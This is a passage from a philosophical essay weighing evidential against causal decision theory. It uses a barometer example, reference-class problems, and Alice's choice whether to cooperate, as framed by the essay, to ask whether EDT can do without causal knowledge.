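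Some defenders of EDT think an agent can discover the relevant patterns without assuming any causes. A commenter on Christiano's post objects that different causal graphs can fit the same correlations. For example, a low barometer reading and low pressure are equally correlated whether the arrow runs from the pressure to the reading or the other way. A reply points out that including the agent's own decisions can distinguish the two graphs. If the agent sometimes turns the needle by hand, her decision to turn it is correlated with the reading but not with the pressure, which suggests that the reading doesn't influence the pressure.

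This works only if the weather doesn't affect when she decides to turn the needle. If she tends to do it when her knees ache, and they ache when the pressure is low, her decision will be correlated with the pressure. She could condition on the ache, but only if she notices it and realizes that it matters. Another commenter objects that Christiano's account already relies on causal knowledge, because it requires the agent to know the inputs to her decision. A defender replies that every decision theory needs access to its inputs, and that this is much less than a full causal model. The reply is fair when the agent can observe the inputs directly, but it doesn't cover influences she is unaware of.

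Alice has the same difficulty deciding which embezzlers resemble her. Suppose she has heard the argument for cooperating, but none of the people in her records had. To apply their figures to herself, she has to judge whether hearing the argument changes how people decide. That is at least partly a causal question, even if she uses the answer only to estimate a conditional probability.

CDT's followers need a reference class too. A doctor who uses a randomized trial to estimate what a drug will do has to judge whether her patient is similar enough to the people in the trial. Needing causal knowledge to choose a class therefore isn't a special weakness of EDT, though it counts against the claim that EDT can do without causes. That need also doesn't settle whether Alice should cooperate. Alice and a follower of CDT could agree about what caused each woman's choice, which class to use and how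 strong the dependence is, and he would still advise her to defect because her choice has no effect on Sue's.
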